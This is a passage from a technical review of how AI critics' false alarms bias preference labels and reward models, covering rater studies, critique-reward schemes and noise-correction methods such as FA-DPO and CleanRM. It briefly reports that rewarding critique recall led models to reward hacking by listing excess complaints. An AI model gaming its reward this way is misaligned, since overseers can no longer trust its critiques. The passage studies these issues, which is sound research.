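When the models were right, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and by 11.5 with Gemini's. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and its help on those raised overall accuracy by about 4.8 points, while its help on the rest lowered it by about 5.6. Overall accuracy therefore barely changed, although raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. The comparison is observational and the assistance did not consist of critiques, so it supports the general point about reliance more than any estimate for critics.

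Even experts who notice an error may not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They caught 51% of the errors that the study classes as false positives. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with planted errors, about as often as when the AI was correct (17%). Of the revisions on planted errors, 17% went in the wrong direction (about 11 of 312 ratings). The experts had already made their own ratings, so the AI's mistakes may have influenced them less than they would a rater who starts from a critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking people to decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance.

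A shared critique can also make raters' errors more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a conference paper with the help of the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one conference paper and the original ratings came after the authors had replied to their reviewers. But if several raters read the same false alarm, their majority vote may repeat the error.

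Developers can also change what the rater sees. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, showing only search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, which was not a statistically significant difference. A critic could likewise show a failing test instead of declaring that the code has a bug. But the benefit may not last, because the evidence no longer helped in a later round with more practised raters.

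### Critiques as input to the reward model

A reward model that reads critiques as text can learn to discount an unreliable critic. Suppose the preference labels are clean and the reward model's input includes whether the critic flagged an answer. Let a be the probability that the critic flags a sound answer and s the probability that it flags a flawed one. By Bayes' rule, a flag changes the log odds that the answer is sound by ln(a/s), and the absence of a flag changes them by ln[(1 − a)/(1 − s)]. With s = 0.8 and a = 0.2, these changes are −1.39 and +1.39. If a rises to 0.5, they shrink to −0.47 and +0.92, and if a equals s, both are zero. The model can also learn to discount particular complaints, such as those about unfamiliar library code, while still giving weight to others.

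Whether the critic must be made more precise depends on where the labels come from. If raters read the same critiques while labeling, their labels will contain some of the critic's false alarms, and the reward model will learn to rely on the critic too much.

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by adding critiques to existing human comparisons. They also measured the quality of the critiques against critiques by GPT-4. Precision is the share of a critique's statements that are factual, and recall is the share of the GPT-4 critique's content that it covers. The last three columns give accuracy on code and reasoning pairs for reward models built from three starting models.

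| Critic | Precision | Recall | Llama 2 7B, base | Command 35B, base | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55% | 72% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.63 | 0.55 | 43% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.69 | 0.62 | 66% | 79% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 67% | 72% | 84% |
| Command R | 0.71 | 0.60 | 59% | 79% | 88% |
| Command R+ | 0.77 | 0.61 | 70% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 75% | 85% | 87% |

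GPT-4 Turbo was the most helpful critic for both base models, while the weakest critic harmed one and helped the other only slightly. But precision alone does not explain the results, because Mixtral and Command R have the same precision, yet Mixtral did better with one base model and Command R did better with the other.

The last column counts against the idea that reward models learn to discount bad critiques. Command R had already been trained on many preferences, yet every critic lowered its accuracy. It could have stayed near 90% by ignoring the critiques, so about 5,000 comparisons were apparently too few to teach it to ignore them. Ye and colleagues did not train a policy with the reward models.

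Another option is to filter out poor critiques before training. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write ten critiques of each answer, each with a score. They kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher average score, then selected or summarised the best critiques. Their reward models reached 89.6% and 90.5% on RewardBench, compared with 86.4% for a standard reward model and 87.3% for Ye and colleagues' method on the same preference data. Without the filter, the models performed poorly, especially on difficult chat questions. But the filter treats the preference labels as correct, so if a false alarm had already reversed a label, it would keep critiques that agreed with the false alarm and discard sound ones.

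### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

Some reward models write a critique of two answers and then choose one. Developers usually train them by rewarding the correct choice, which a model can reach by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that correct choices often came with critiques that were wrong or dwelt on trivial points. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one 7-billion-parameter reward model.

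Their method gives a bonus when the choice is correct and the critique's main points also match those of a human critique. This raised accuracy for both models they tested, compared with rewarding the choice alone. They avoided a bonus based only on recall because it tended to lead to reward hacking. A model can raise its recall by listing as many complaints as possible.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used a list of key points that a good critique should cover. If a critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is

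2m / (2m + u + 2e).

If there are four key points, a critique that gets three right and omits one scores 0.86, while one that gets three right and misstates the fourth scores 0.75. The formula therefore penalizes a misstatement more than an omission, but it does not penalize an invented flaw that matches none of the key points. The method beat training on choices alone on all seven benchmarks.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct choice by a measure of how well the model's ordered list of reasons matches human reasons. Suppose a person gave two reasons and the model lists both plus an invented one. The measure is 0.58 if the invented reason comes first, 0.83 if it comes second and 1 if it comes last. This encourages the model to put real flaws first, but does not penalize it for adding false ones at the end.

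Other methods do not use human critiques. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) estimates a critique's quality from how often a model answers correctly after reading it. Using this estimate to reduce noise in the rewards improved both critiques and answers in a mathematics test. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards critiques that resemble other critiques of the same answers, and performance fell when the reward favoured unusual critiques instead. But agreement is a weak safeguard when critics make the same mistakes, as the panel of nine AI judges did.

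The most relevant evidence about policies comes from *R-Align* (2026), which trains reward models to give sound reasons as well as make correct choices. It reports that policies trained with these reward models performed better and more stably. The experiment changed the overall quality of the reasoning, so it does not isolate the effect of false alarms.

### Does a more precise critic miss more flaws?

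A critic can always become more precise by reporting only the flaws it is surest of, but it will then miss more flaws. Suppose a critic has s = 0.8 and a = 0.2, and a developer makes it stricter, so that s falls to 0.6 and a to 0.05. If half of the answers are flawed, precision rises from 80% to 92%. But J falls from 0.6 to 0.55, so under the simple rater model the share of correct labels falls from 80% to 77.5%.

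Better training can avoid this trade-off. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics for school mathematics problems and based the rewards on how another model revised its answer after reading the critique. One version gave a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right, and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. That critic helped fix more wrong answers but failed to keep right ones right. Other versions made the critic too conservative. Each version made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. When the researchers instead rewarded the critic for a correct verdict on the original answer, it improved on both. CriticGPT likewise had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with similar training.

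A stricter critic can be worth using even if its J is lower, provided it removes the false alarms that cause wrong rankings. In the earlier example, the critic wrongly flagged 65% of sound programs that called unfamiliar library code and detected only 50% of subtle bugs, so the faulty program won most comparisons between the two. Suppose the stricter critic flags 20% of those sound programs and no other sound ones, and detects 30% of subtle bugs and 70% of other bugs. Its averages are again a = 0.05 and s = 0.6, so fewer labels are correct overall. But those sound programs now win 55% of their comparisons with subtly flawed ones, up from 42.5%, and a reward model with enough labels would rank every pair correctly. If the stricter critic detected fewer than 20% of subtle bugs, those pairs would still be ranked in the wrong order.

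## Do false alarms depend on what the answer says?

The simple corrections assume that a critic flags every sound answer with the same probability. Researchers can test this by comparing how often the same critic flags different kinds of sound answers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 allow several such comparisons, and most show large differences. The main exceptions are critics that flag too few answers for their false-alarm rates to vary much.

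### Harder questions

Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, a 2025 study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, in which verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Fifteen language models judged one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often a range of models solved it. False alarms rose with difficulty in all three subjects, while the detection rate showed no clear trend.

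Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer when their own solution is wrong. A language model that reviewed the false alarms on hard problems found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39.1% of them.

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same question, so they share its difficulty. A critic of this kind therefore makes labels less reliable on hard questions without favouring one style of answer. Suppose its detection rate is 0.6 everywhere. By the earlier formula, the flip rate is 20% on the easiest questions and 44.5% on the hardest, which averages to about 32% in a dataset with equal numbers of both. A developer who corrects every pair with that average gets a win probability for sound answers of 134% on easy questions and 66% on hard ones, when both should be 100%. As with any wrongly assumed flip rate, the answers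 are still ranked correctly, but the gaps between them are wrong.

The order reverses only if the false-alarm rate exceeds the detection rate, which is most likely when wrong answers are hard to spot. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen2.5-72B verifier caught 68% of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If a critic had a 17% detection rate and a 49% false-alarm rate, the simple rater would prefer the wrong answer 66% of the time. This combination is hypothetical because the two rates come from different sets of answers. Verifiers also accepted more of the stronger models' correct answers, so the real effect is probably smaller.

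Labels can be better on hard problems even when the false-alarm rate is higher. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to criticise its own mathematics solutions as it wrote them. It wrongly rejected 17.9% of its correct answers on AIME24, a difficult competition, and 3.8% on the easier MATH-500 test. However, it caught 60.3% of its wrong answers on AIME24 and only 32.6% on MATH-500, so J was higher on the harder test (0.42 against 0.29). The critic flagged more answers of both kinds on AIME24, as you would expect if it had learned that most answers to hard problems are wrong. The AIME24 false-alarm rate probably comes from only 12 rejections among 67 correct answers.

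### Sound answers that resemble wrong ones

Differences in false-alarm rates between answers to the same question are more dangerous, because they can train a reward model to reward the wrong features. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested for this with matched answers. It used internet standards documents, whose publisher records which documents have been replaced by later ones. Four AI judges checked whether an answer cited a document in force on a given date.

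The researchers wrote three kinds of sound answer. The first cited the current document, and the second cited an old document for a date before its replacement existed. The third kind, called decoys, cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The table shows how often each judge wrongly objected that a cited document was not in force. For these results, the judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents but no record of replacements.

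| Judge | Current document | Old document, earlier date | Decoy, near-identical titles | Decoy, different titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 33 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 8 of 33 | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 33 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 9 of 33 | 0 of 15 |

Every false alarm on a decoy involved two documents with nearly the same title. If titles made no difference, each judge would have had a 2% to 9% chance of producing this pattern. The judges sometimes flagged the same decoys, so the four results are not independent. Still, the pattern is consistent with judges treating a close resemblance between documents as evidence that the newer one replaced the older.

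GPT-5.5 has a false-alarm rate of 24% on these decoys. Under the simple rater model, the decoys would therefore lose 62% of comparisons with equally good answers that are not flagged. A reward model would learn to score the decoys 0.49 lower, and might learn to penalise citations of older documents even when those documents are still valid.

Most of these errors disappeared when Shah and colleagues added a correct record of the cited document's status. False alarms on decoys fell to zero for three judges and from nine to four for Claude. But the judges also relied on the record when it was incomplete. Gemini caught 23 of 24 outdated citations from the documents alone, but only one when the record wrongly listed the cited documents as in force. With a warning that the record was incomplete, most of the outdated citations were caught again, but the false alarms on decoys also returned.

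Format and subject also affect false alarms, at least for simple programs that compare a final answer with a reference. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct general science answers. These programs do not write critiques, but when used as rewards they can favour "1/2" over "0.5", just as a critic can favour familiar code.

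None of these studies reports false alarms by answer length, so the used-car example, in which longer answers draw more false alarms, remains a prediction.

### Some complaints are less reliable than others

A critic can be reliable about one kind of flaw and unreliable about another. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked language models to review engineering requirements, which specify what a system must do. The main test used 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three reviewers agreed on which requirements failed each of seven quality criteria, and the researchers ran each model 100 times.

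Claude Opus 4.7 had a median false-alarm rate of 11% and a median detection rate of 33%. About half of its flags were correct. The table shows its median rates for each criterion. The number of sound requirements is calculated from the published rates.

| Criterion | Sound requirements | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the standard form | 3 | 67% | 50% |
| Has only one interpretation | 9 | 33% | 50% |
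| States one thing only | 11 | 18% | 50% |
| Is necessary | 12 | 17% | 0% |
| Is complete | 11 | 9% | 50% |
| Has the right level of detail | 11 | 0% | 50% |
| Reflects the actual need | 4 | 0% | 11% |

Every complaint that a requirement was unnecessary was false, because the model never flagged the one requirement that really was unnecessary. Complaints about form were little better than chance, with mean rates of about 45% for false alarms and 44% for detection. The 67% in the table represents two of only three sound requirements, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, a rater who gave every complaint equal weight would be relying on some that carry almost no information.

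The rates also differed between sets of requirements. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of sound items in the main set, but only 3% in a second set, whose 20 requirements were written by engineering students and had more obvious faults. A developer who measured the false-alarm rate on one set and used it to correct labels on the other would make a large error.

The bias can reverse direction depending on which complaints the rater acts on. In Shah and colleagues' study, judge models that rarely called a current document outdated often found something else wrong with the answer. When shown both documents, Gemini raised at least one complaint against 46% of the sound answers citing the current document and 13% of the decoys. GPT-5.5 did so for 21% and 17%. A rater who acted only on complaints about outdated documents would penalise decoys, while one who acted on every complaint would favour them. The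 researchers suspect that the wording of their questions provoked the extra complaints, since each question named the older document's title while the answer cited the newer one.

### When a "sound" answer has a real flaw

Some apparent false alarms are correct. For several of the decoys that judges flagged, newer documents described a new version of the same protocol. The older version was officially in force, but a reader who asked which document specified the protocol could reasonably want the newer one.

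Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its final result matched the reference, even if the reasoning was faulty. A verifier that rejected a lucky guess for its bad reasoning would therefore raise the false-alarm rate. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of correct answers on hard multiple-choice questions, so some of the 49.0% may be justified rejections.

A few mislabelled items can distort a low rate. Suppose a critic's true false-alarm rate is 2% and its detection rate is 60%, but 5% of the supposedly sound answers in a test set are flawed. The measured false-alarm rate is then

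0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 4.9%,

more than twice the true rate. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, found ambiguities and contradictions in some source questions that were labelled as correct. They kept a question for their false-alarm test only if two validators both judged it valid, which reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it.

Nearly all of these rates also come from fixed sets of answers, as Gupta and Joshi point out, but a policy's answers change during training. A rate measured before training may not hold for the answers the policy later learns to produce.

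### Why most flags can be wrong

A critic's flags become less reliable when real flaws are rare. Suppose 5% of answers are flawed, and a critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 answers, it flags 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are on flawed answers.

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, ran into this problem with its automated evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that 21 evaluators raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 test cases, only 24 (0.6%) of which were correct. Since the evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts, their average false-alarm rate was only about 7.6%. After the team recalibrated them, the evaluators raised 88 flags, 43 of them correct. The false-alarm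 rate had fallen below 0.1%, but about half of the flags were still false.

Before the changes, the evaluator that looked for shallow answers flagged 54.71% of cases, while the median evaluator flagged 1.9%. These figures include some real failures, so they are not pure false-alarm rates. The team rewrote many of the instructions to require clear or pervasive faults, and often ran a judge several times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. It also simplified checklists, because each item gave the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. In the used-car example, each claim adds a chance of a false alarm in the same way.

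The flag rate for shallow answers fell to 0.12%. The stricter, recalibrated evaluators still caught all 570 failures in a separate test set. The team had deliberately made those failures blatant, so the result does not show how many subtle ones the evaluators missed.

The rarity of flaws matters for a reward model because it means most pairs contain two sound answers. In the example with 5% flawed answers, 1,000 random pairs include about 902 with two sound answers and 95 with one sound and one flawed. The critic flags exactly one answer in about 162 of the 902 pairs and 70 of the 95. Roughly 70% of the preferences decided by flags are therefore between two sound answers.

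When raters compare two sound answers, the choices caused by false alarms cancel out only if those false alarms are unrelated to content. False alarms that depend on content can therefore matter most when the policy is already good and raters mainly compare sound answers.

### Critics that rarely raise false alarms

Some critics avoid most of this problem by flagging very little. The false-alarm test in *MMPCBench* gave seven models 639 questions, each in a valid version and a deliberately flawed one. The flaws were in the user's text or images, not in an answer, and the researchers did not tell the models to look for them. The last column shows the share of flags that would be correct if only 5% of questions were flawed.

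| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | J | Correct flags, 50% flawed | Correct flags, 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 0.40 | 76% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 0.38 | 96% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 0.37 | 97% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7% | 20.3% | 0.35 | 73% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.3% | 2.0% | 0.32 | 94% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6% | 21.8% | 0.31 | 71% | 11% |
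| GPT-5 mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 0.24 | 96% | 59% |

The Qwen models found more flaws than the others but raised many more false alarms. But within the Qwen family, larger models did better on both measures, so a model can find more flaws without raising more false alarms.

Qwen3-VL-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have nearly the same J, so the simple rater would get about 70% of labels right with either one. But Claude's false-alarm rate is one twelfth of Qwen's, which leaves much less room for bias against particular kinds of input without flaws. Claude's lower detection rate could cause a different bias if the flaws it misses are mostly of one kind.

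*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers whose rejections are much more reliable than their acceptances. The clearest example is a valid software test, because a program that fails it is wrong but one that passes may still contain a bug. Such a test raises no false alarms, so its misses can weaken the simple rater's preference for the sound answer but cannot reverse it.

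Language models can come close to this. Two Qwen models that checked solutions to olympiad mathematics problems were right in 95.8% and 97.4% of their rejections. Their false-alarm rates, calculated from the published figures, were about 0.5% and 0.2%. But they caught only 12.5% and 8.8% of the wrong solutions, so the simple rater would get 56% and 54% of labels right. Their rejections were also so accurate partly because about half of the solutions were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, the same models would have been right in about 55% and 69% of their rejections.

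The researchers trained policies on rejections alone, without rewarding accepted answers. Across five benchmarks, this method beat GRPO on average. The smaller model solved 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% under GRPO. On the olympiad problems, the only benchmark that used a language model as verifier, the method led by 0.9 points with the smaller model and trailed by 0.5 with the larger one.

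Training a critic to find more flaws may also raise a low false-alarm rate. Before reinforcement learning, Xu, Lan and colleagues' self-critic wrongly rejected an average of 1.2% of correct answers and caught 11.4% of wrong ones. Training raised these rates to 10.2% and 42.6%, and J rose from 0.10 to 0.32. Across five mathematics tests, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 3.4% before training and from 3.8% to 17.9% afterwards.

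## Can the error rates be estimated, and do corrections then work?

The simple corrections use one flip rate for every pair, but a critic's false alarms depend on content. Correcting with the average rate cannot repair a wrong ranking, and estimating a separate rate for each pair requires information that the noisy labels do not contain.

### One flip rate never changes the winner

As noted earlier, the unbiased loss aims for a corrected win probability of (q − e)/(1 − 2e), where q is an answer's chance of winning in the recorded data and e is the assumed flip rate, below one half. Subtracting one half gives

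(q − e)/(1 − 2e) − ½ = (q − ½)/(1 − 2e).

Since 1 − 2e is positive, a reward model flexible enough to give every pair its own gap will rank each pair the same way with or without the correction, whatever value of e the developer chooses. A less flexible model has to trade off how well it fits different pairs, so the correction can change some of its rankings.

In the used-car example, false alarms made the shorter of two correct answers win 58.8% of comparisons. Correcting with e = 0.2 raises this to 64.6% and widens the spurious gap from 0.354 to 0.602. With β = 0.1, the closed-form policy multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by about 35 without the correction and by about 410 with it.

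The correction also widens real gaps. If a better answer wins 70% of its recorded comparisons, a gap of 0.85, the correction raises this to 83%, a gap of 1.61. The spurious gap was 42% of this real gap before the correction and is 37% after it, so the balance between length and quality hardly changes. The correction divides small gaps by roughly 1 − 2e. The policy depends only on the gap divided by β, so the effect is close to keeping the uncorrected scores and lowering β by 40%.

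Giving each pair its own flip rate does not let the correction reverse a wrong ranking if that rate is below one half and the same in both directions, because the proof then applies to each pair separately. A reversal requires a flip rate above one half or a rate that differs between the two directions.

Two rates would solve the used-car example. Suppose users like the two answers equally and raters settle ties by their own preference. False alarms then reverse the same shares of labels as before: 24% of those that should favour the fuller answer and 6.4% of those that should favour the shorter one. If p is the fuller answer's true chance of winning, its recorded chance is

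0.76p + 0.064(1 − p).

Setting this equal to the recorded 41.2% gives p = 50%, and the spurious gap disappears. The correction works here because it uses the right two error rates for this pair.

### Why noisy labels do not reveal their own error rates

The recorded labels cannot supply those two numbers. Each row of the table below would lead the shorter answer to win 58.8% of comparisons.

| What users prefer | What happens to the labels |
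|---|---|
| The shorter answer, 58.8% of the time | Nothing |
| The shorter answer, 64.6% of the time | 20% flip, in both directions equally |
| Both answers equally | 24% of labels for the fuller answer flip, and 6.4% of those for the shorter one |
| The fuller answer, 70% of the time | Raters follow the critic's flags and toss a coin on ties |

The data provide one number for this pair, 58.8%, but the explanation has three unknowns (the true preference and two error rates). A true preference and a consistent error can therefore produce identical data, and more labels of the same kind would only measure the 58.8% more precisely. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes error rates for individual examples as generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone.

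An average error rate is easier to estimate than one that depends on content. If a developer has answers known to be sound, the share that the critic flags estimates its false-alarm rate. Some methods search the data for examples whose correct label is nearly certain, while others assume that similar examples share the same correct label. A few hundred examples with known labels may be enough to estimate a single rate, but when the rate depends on content, the developer needs some for every kind of content.

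Estimates made without clean labels can differ widely. Chowdhury and colleagues chose a flip rate of 10% for Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the error-finding tool Cleanlab on the same data, and it marked 39% of the labels as suspicious, compared with 6% for UltraFeedback. Cleanlab flags labels that contradict a classifier's predictions, so honest disagreement between raters can inflate its count.

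### Predicting flips from features of the pair

Xu and colleagues make the problem solvable by assuming that a few features of a pair determine its flip rate. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), predicts the rate for a pair x by logistic regression:

ε(x) = σ(ω · h(x) + ω₀).

Training sets the weights ω and ω₀. The features h(x) are the average and absolute difference of the two answers' length, log-probability under the policy (a measure related to perplexity) and reward under DPO. Swapping the answers doesn't change these features. The reasoning is that long answers demand more of a rater, and that text with high perplexity tends to be harder to understand.

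The policy then trains with the forward correction described earlier, but with the flip rate predicted for each pair. Suppose the policy scores the recorded loser 2 points above the recorded winner. FA-DPO narrows this gap with strength 0.23 if the predicted rate is 20% and makes no update if it is 50%. At 80%, FA-DPO treats the label as evidence for the other answer and widens the gap with strength 0.09, which a correction with a single rate below 50% cannot do.

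Xu and colleagues prove that, if the flip rates are correct, the method's loss on noisy data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data. They also prove that the weights of the flip model converge quickly to their correct values if the policy already predicts the true preference probabilities and the features vary enough. Each proof assumes that either the flip rates or the policy is already correct, so together they do not show that the method can learn both from noisy data.

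Under this loss, "A is better and labels rarely flip" fits a pair exactly as well as "B is better and labels usually flip". If p is the policy's probability that the recorded winner is truly better and ε is the flip rate, the predicted probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which stays the same when p is replaced with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε. Choosing between the two explanations depends on the assumed form of the flip rate and the policy's starting point. FA-DPO therefore begins with a warm-up phase that fits the flip model using what the policy has learned early in training. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

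To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a random flip model on features of the same kind, adjusted it to reverse a chosen share of the labels, and reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded 80%. They gave FA-DPO only the length features, so it lacked the full rule for the flips. The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Pythia-1B, on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback and from a version of the helpful-harmless data with clearer differences between answers.

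| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Helpful-harmless, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| Label smoothing | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 60.9 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

With 40% of the labels reversed, the methods that use a single rate did only slightly better than DPO, or did worse. This agrees with the proof, because the flips covered whole regions of the data and a single rate cannot reverse the labels in a region. FA-DPO's performance barely dropped, but the test favoured it because the added errors had the form that its flip model assumes.

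FA-DPO's advantage in answer quality was less consistent. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, Pythia-1B's win rate over the model before preference training was 69.8% with FA-DPO and 67.3% with the best alternative. The figures were 68.5% and 56.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 59.0% and 45.0% for Mistral-7B. With the original UltraFeedback labels, which contained only the errors already in the data, FA-DPO was about 5 points more accurate than ordinary DPO, but their win rates were within 0.2 points of each other.

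### Could FA-DPO mistake a real preference for noise?

FA-DPO's features could do so, because length affects what people want as well as how often they make mistakes. Suppose a policy has learned from most questions that fuller answers are better, and gives them an 80% chance of winning. On quick factual questions, however, users honestly choose the shorter answer 70% of the time. Training could lower the policy's prediction for those questions to 30%. It could also keep the 80% and raise the flip rate for pairs with a large difference in length to 83%, since

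0.8 − 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.30.

Both solutions fit the labels equally well. With the second, the method treats what users want as noise and trains the policy towards long answers. The warm-up may favour that solution, because it fits the flip model while the policy still scores answers as it did early in training. The reward features add to the risk, because the policy's own scores then affect which labels are treated as wrong.

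The reported tests provide little evidence about this danger. On the helpful-harmless data, ordinary DPO predicted 98.9% of the clean test labels, so those labels contain little honest disagreement. The added flips were errors by construction, and the experiments included no group of users whose real preferences went against the general pattern.

FA-DPO can also treat noise as a real preference. If users like two answers equally, any flip rate that is the same in both directions leaves the result at 50%. FA-DPO therefore fits the 58.8% in the used-car example as a real preference for the shorter answer, not as an effect of false alarms. It could represent the bias if the flip rate depended on which answer the critic flagged and on the direction of the flip, but the labels alone would still not be enough to determine how much of the 58.8% was bias.

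### Calibrating the rates on a few clean labels

CleanRM gets the missing information from a small set of clean labels. It applies to single answers marked good or bad, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons to future work. In the critic's terms, it estimates the false-alarm rate a(x) and the miss rate m(x) = 1 − s(x) for each answer x.

A small neural network predicts both rates from a language model's internal representation of the question and answer. The method then converts each recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the correct one:

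r̂ = (r − m) / (1 − a − m).

For a critic with a = 0.1 and m = 0.3, the corrected score is 1.17 for a pass and −0.5 for a flag. A sound answer passes 90% of the time, so its corrected score averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A flawed answer passes 30% of the time, so its corrected score averages 0.

CleanRM next compares these estimates with the clean labels using optimal transport, which matches one set of examples to another with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between two examples is the difference between their labels plus the distance between their answers' representations. Training adjusts the predicted rates to lower the total mismatch, so that similar answers end up with similar labels. The rates are then fixed, and the reward model trains on the two-rate unbiased loss given earlier, with separate a and m for each answer.

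Pan and colleagues prove that this loss equals the clean loss on average if the rates are correct and a(x) + m(x) is below 1 for every answer. Guaranteeing that the rates are correct is harder. Suppose half of a group of similar answers are truly sound, and the critic passes 60% of the group. Rates of a = 0.1 and m = 0.3 fit these figures, but so do a = 0 and m = 0.2. They avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the clean set has both good and bad answers close to each noisy one, and that the matching brings the estimates for each kind into line with clean labels of the same kind.

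Either pair of rates recovers the correct average for this group, 50%, so the ambiguity may not harm the reward model. But a developer could not tell from these rates whether the critic raises false alarms. Checking answers that the critic has already judged would settle this, because the developer could then calculate both error rates by counting the critic's mistakes. About 100 sound answers of one kind are enough to measure a 10% false-alarm rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

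Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean, which is roughly 1,800 labels in HelpSteer, a set of about 37,000 rated answers. They reversed some of the other labels at random, with a probability that depended on another reward model's prediction for the answer. The table shows R² on clean test labels. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

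| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One rate for all answers, unbiased loss | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Two rates per answer, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the best of 20 earlier methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single rate for all answers improved R² on all three datasets. This is compatible with the proof because R² depends on the predicted values, not just their order. Most of the remaining improvement came from letting the rates vary between answers. CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error, but several other methods had a lower mean absolute error on each dataset.

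No baseline was trained on the clean labels alone. Every method added a small network to an existing reward model, and that network might learn a lot from just the 1,800 clean labels. The comparison therefore does not show how much the noisy labels added to the clean ones.

Pan and colleagues also trained policies with the reward models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B gave safe replies in 79% of cases with CleanRM, 75% with TrainRef and 67% with no correction. The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused all requests would have scored 100%.

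Their earlier method, SelectiveRM, needs no clean labels. It also uses optimal transport, but matches only a chosen share of the data and leaves out labels that differ from those of similar answers. It beat uncorrected training on the same three datasets, with R² of 0.308 against 0.087 on HelpSteer. In the *CleanRM* comparison it came close to TrainRef. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern. The critic that flags 65% of sound programs with unfamiliar library code makes such errors. Most labels on those programs are wrong, so SelectiveRM would tend to discard the correct ones as exceptions.

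### Noise filters on errors that depend on content

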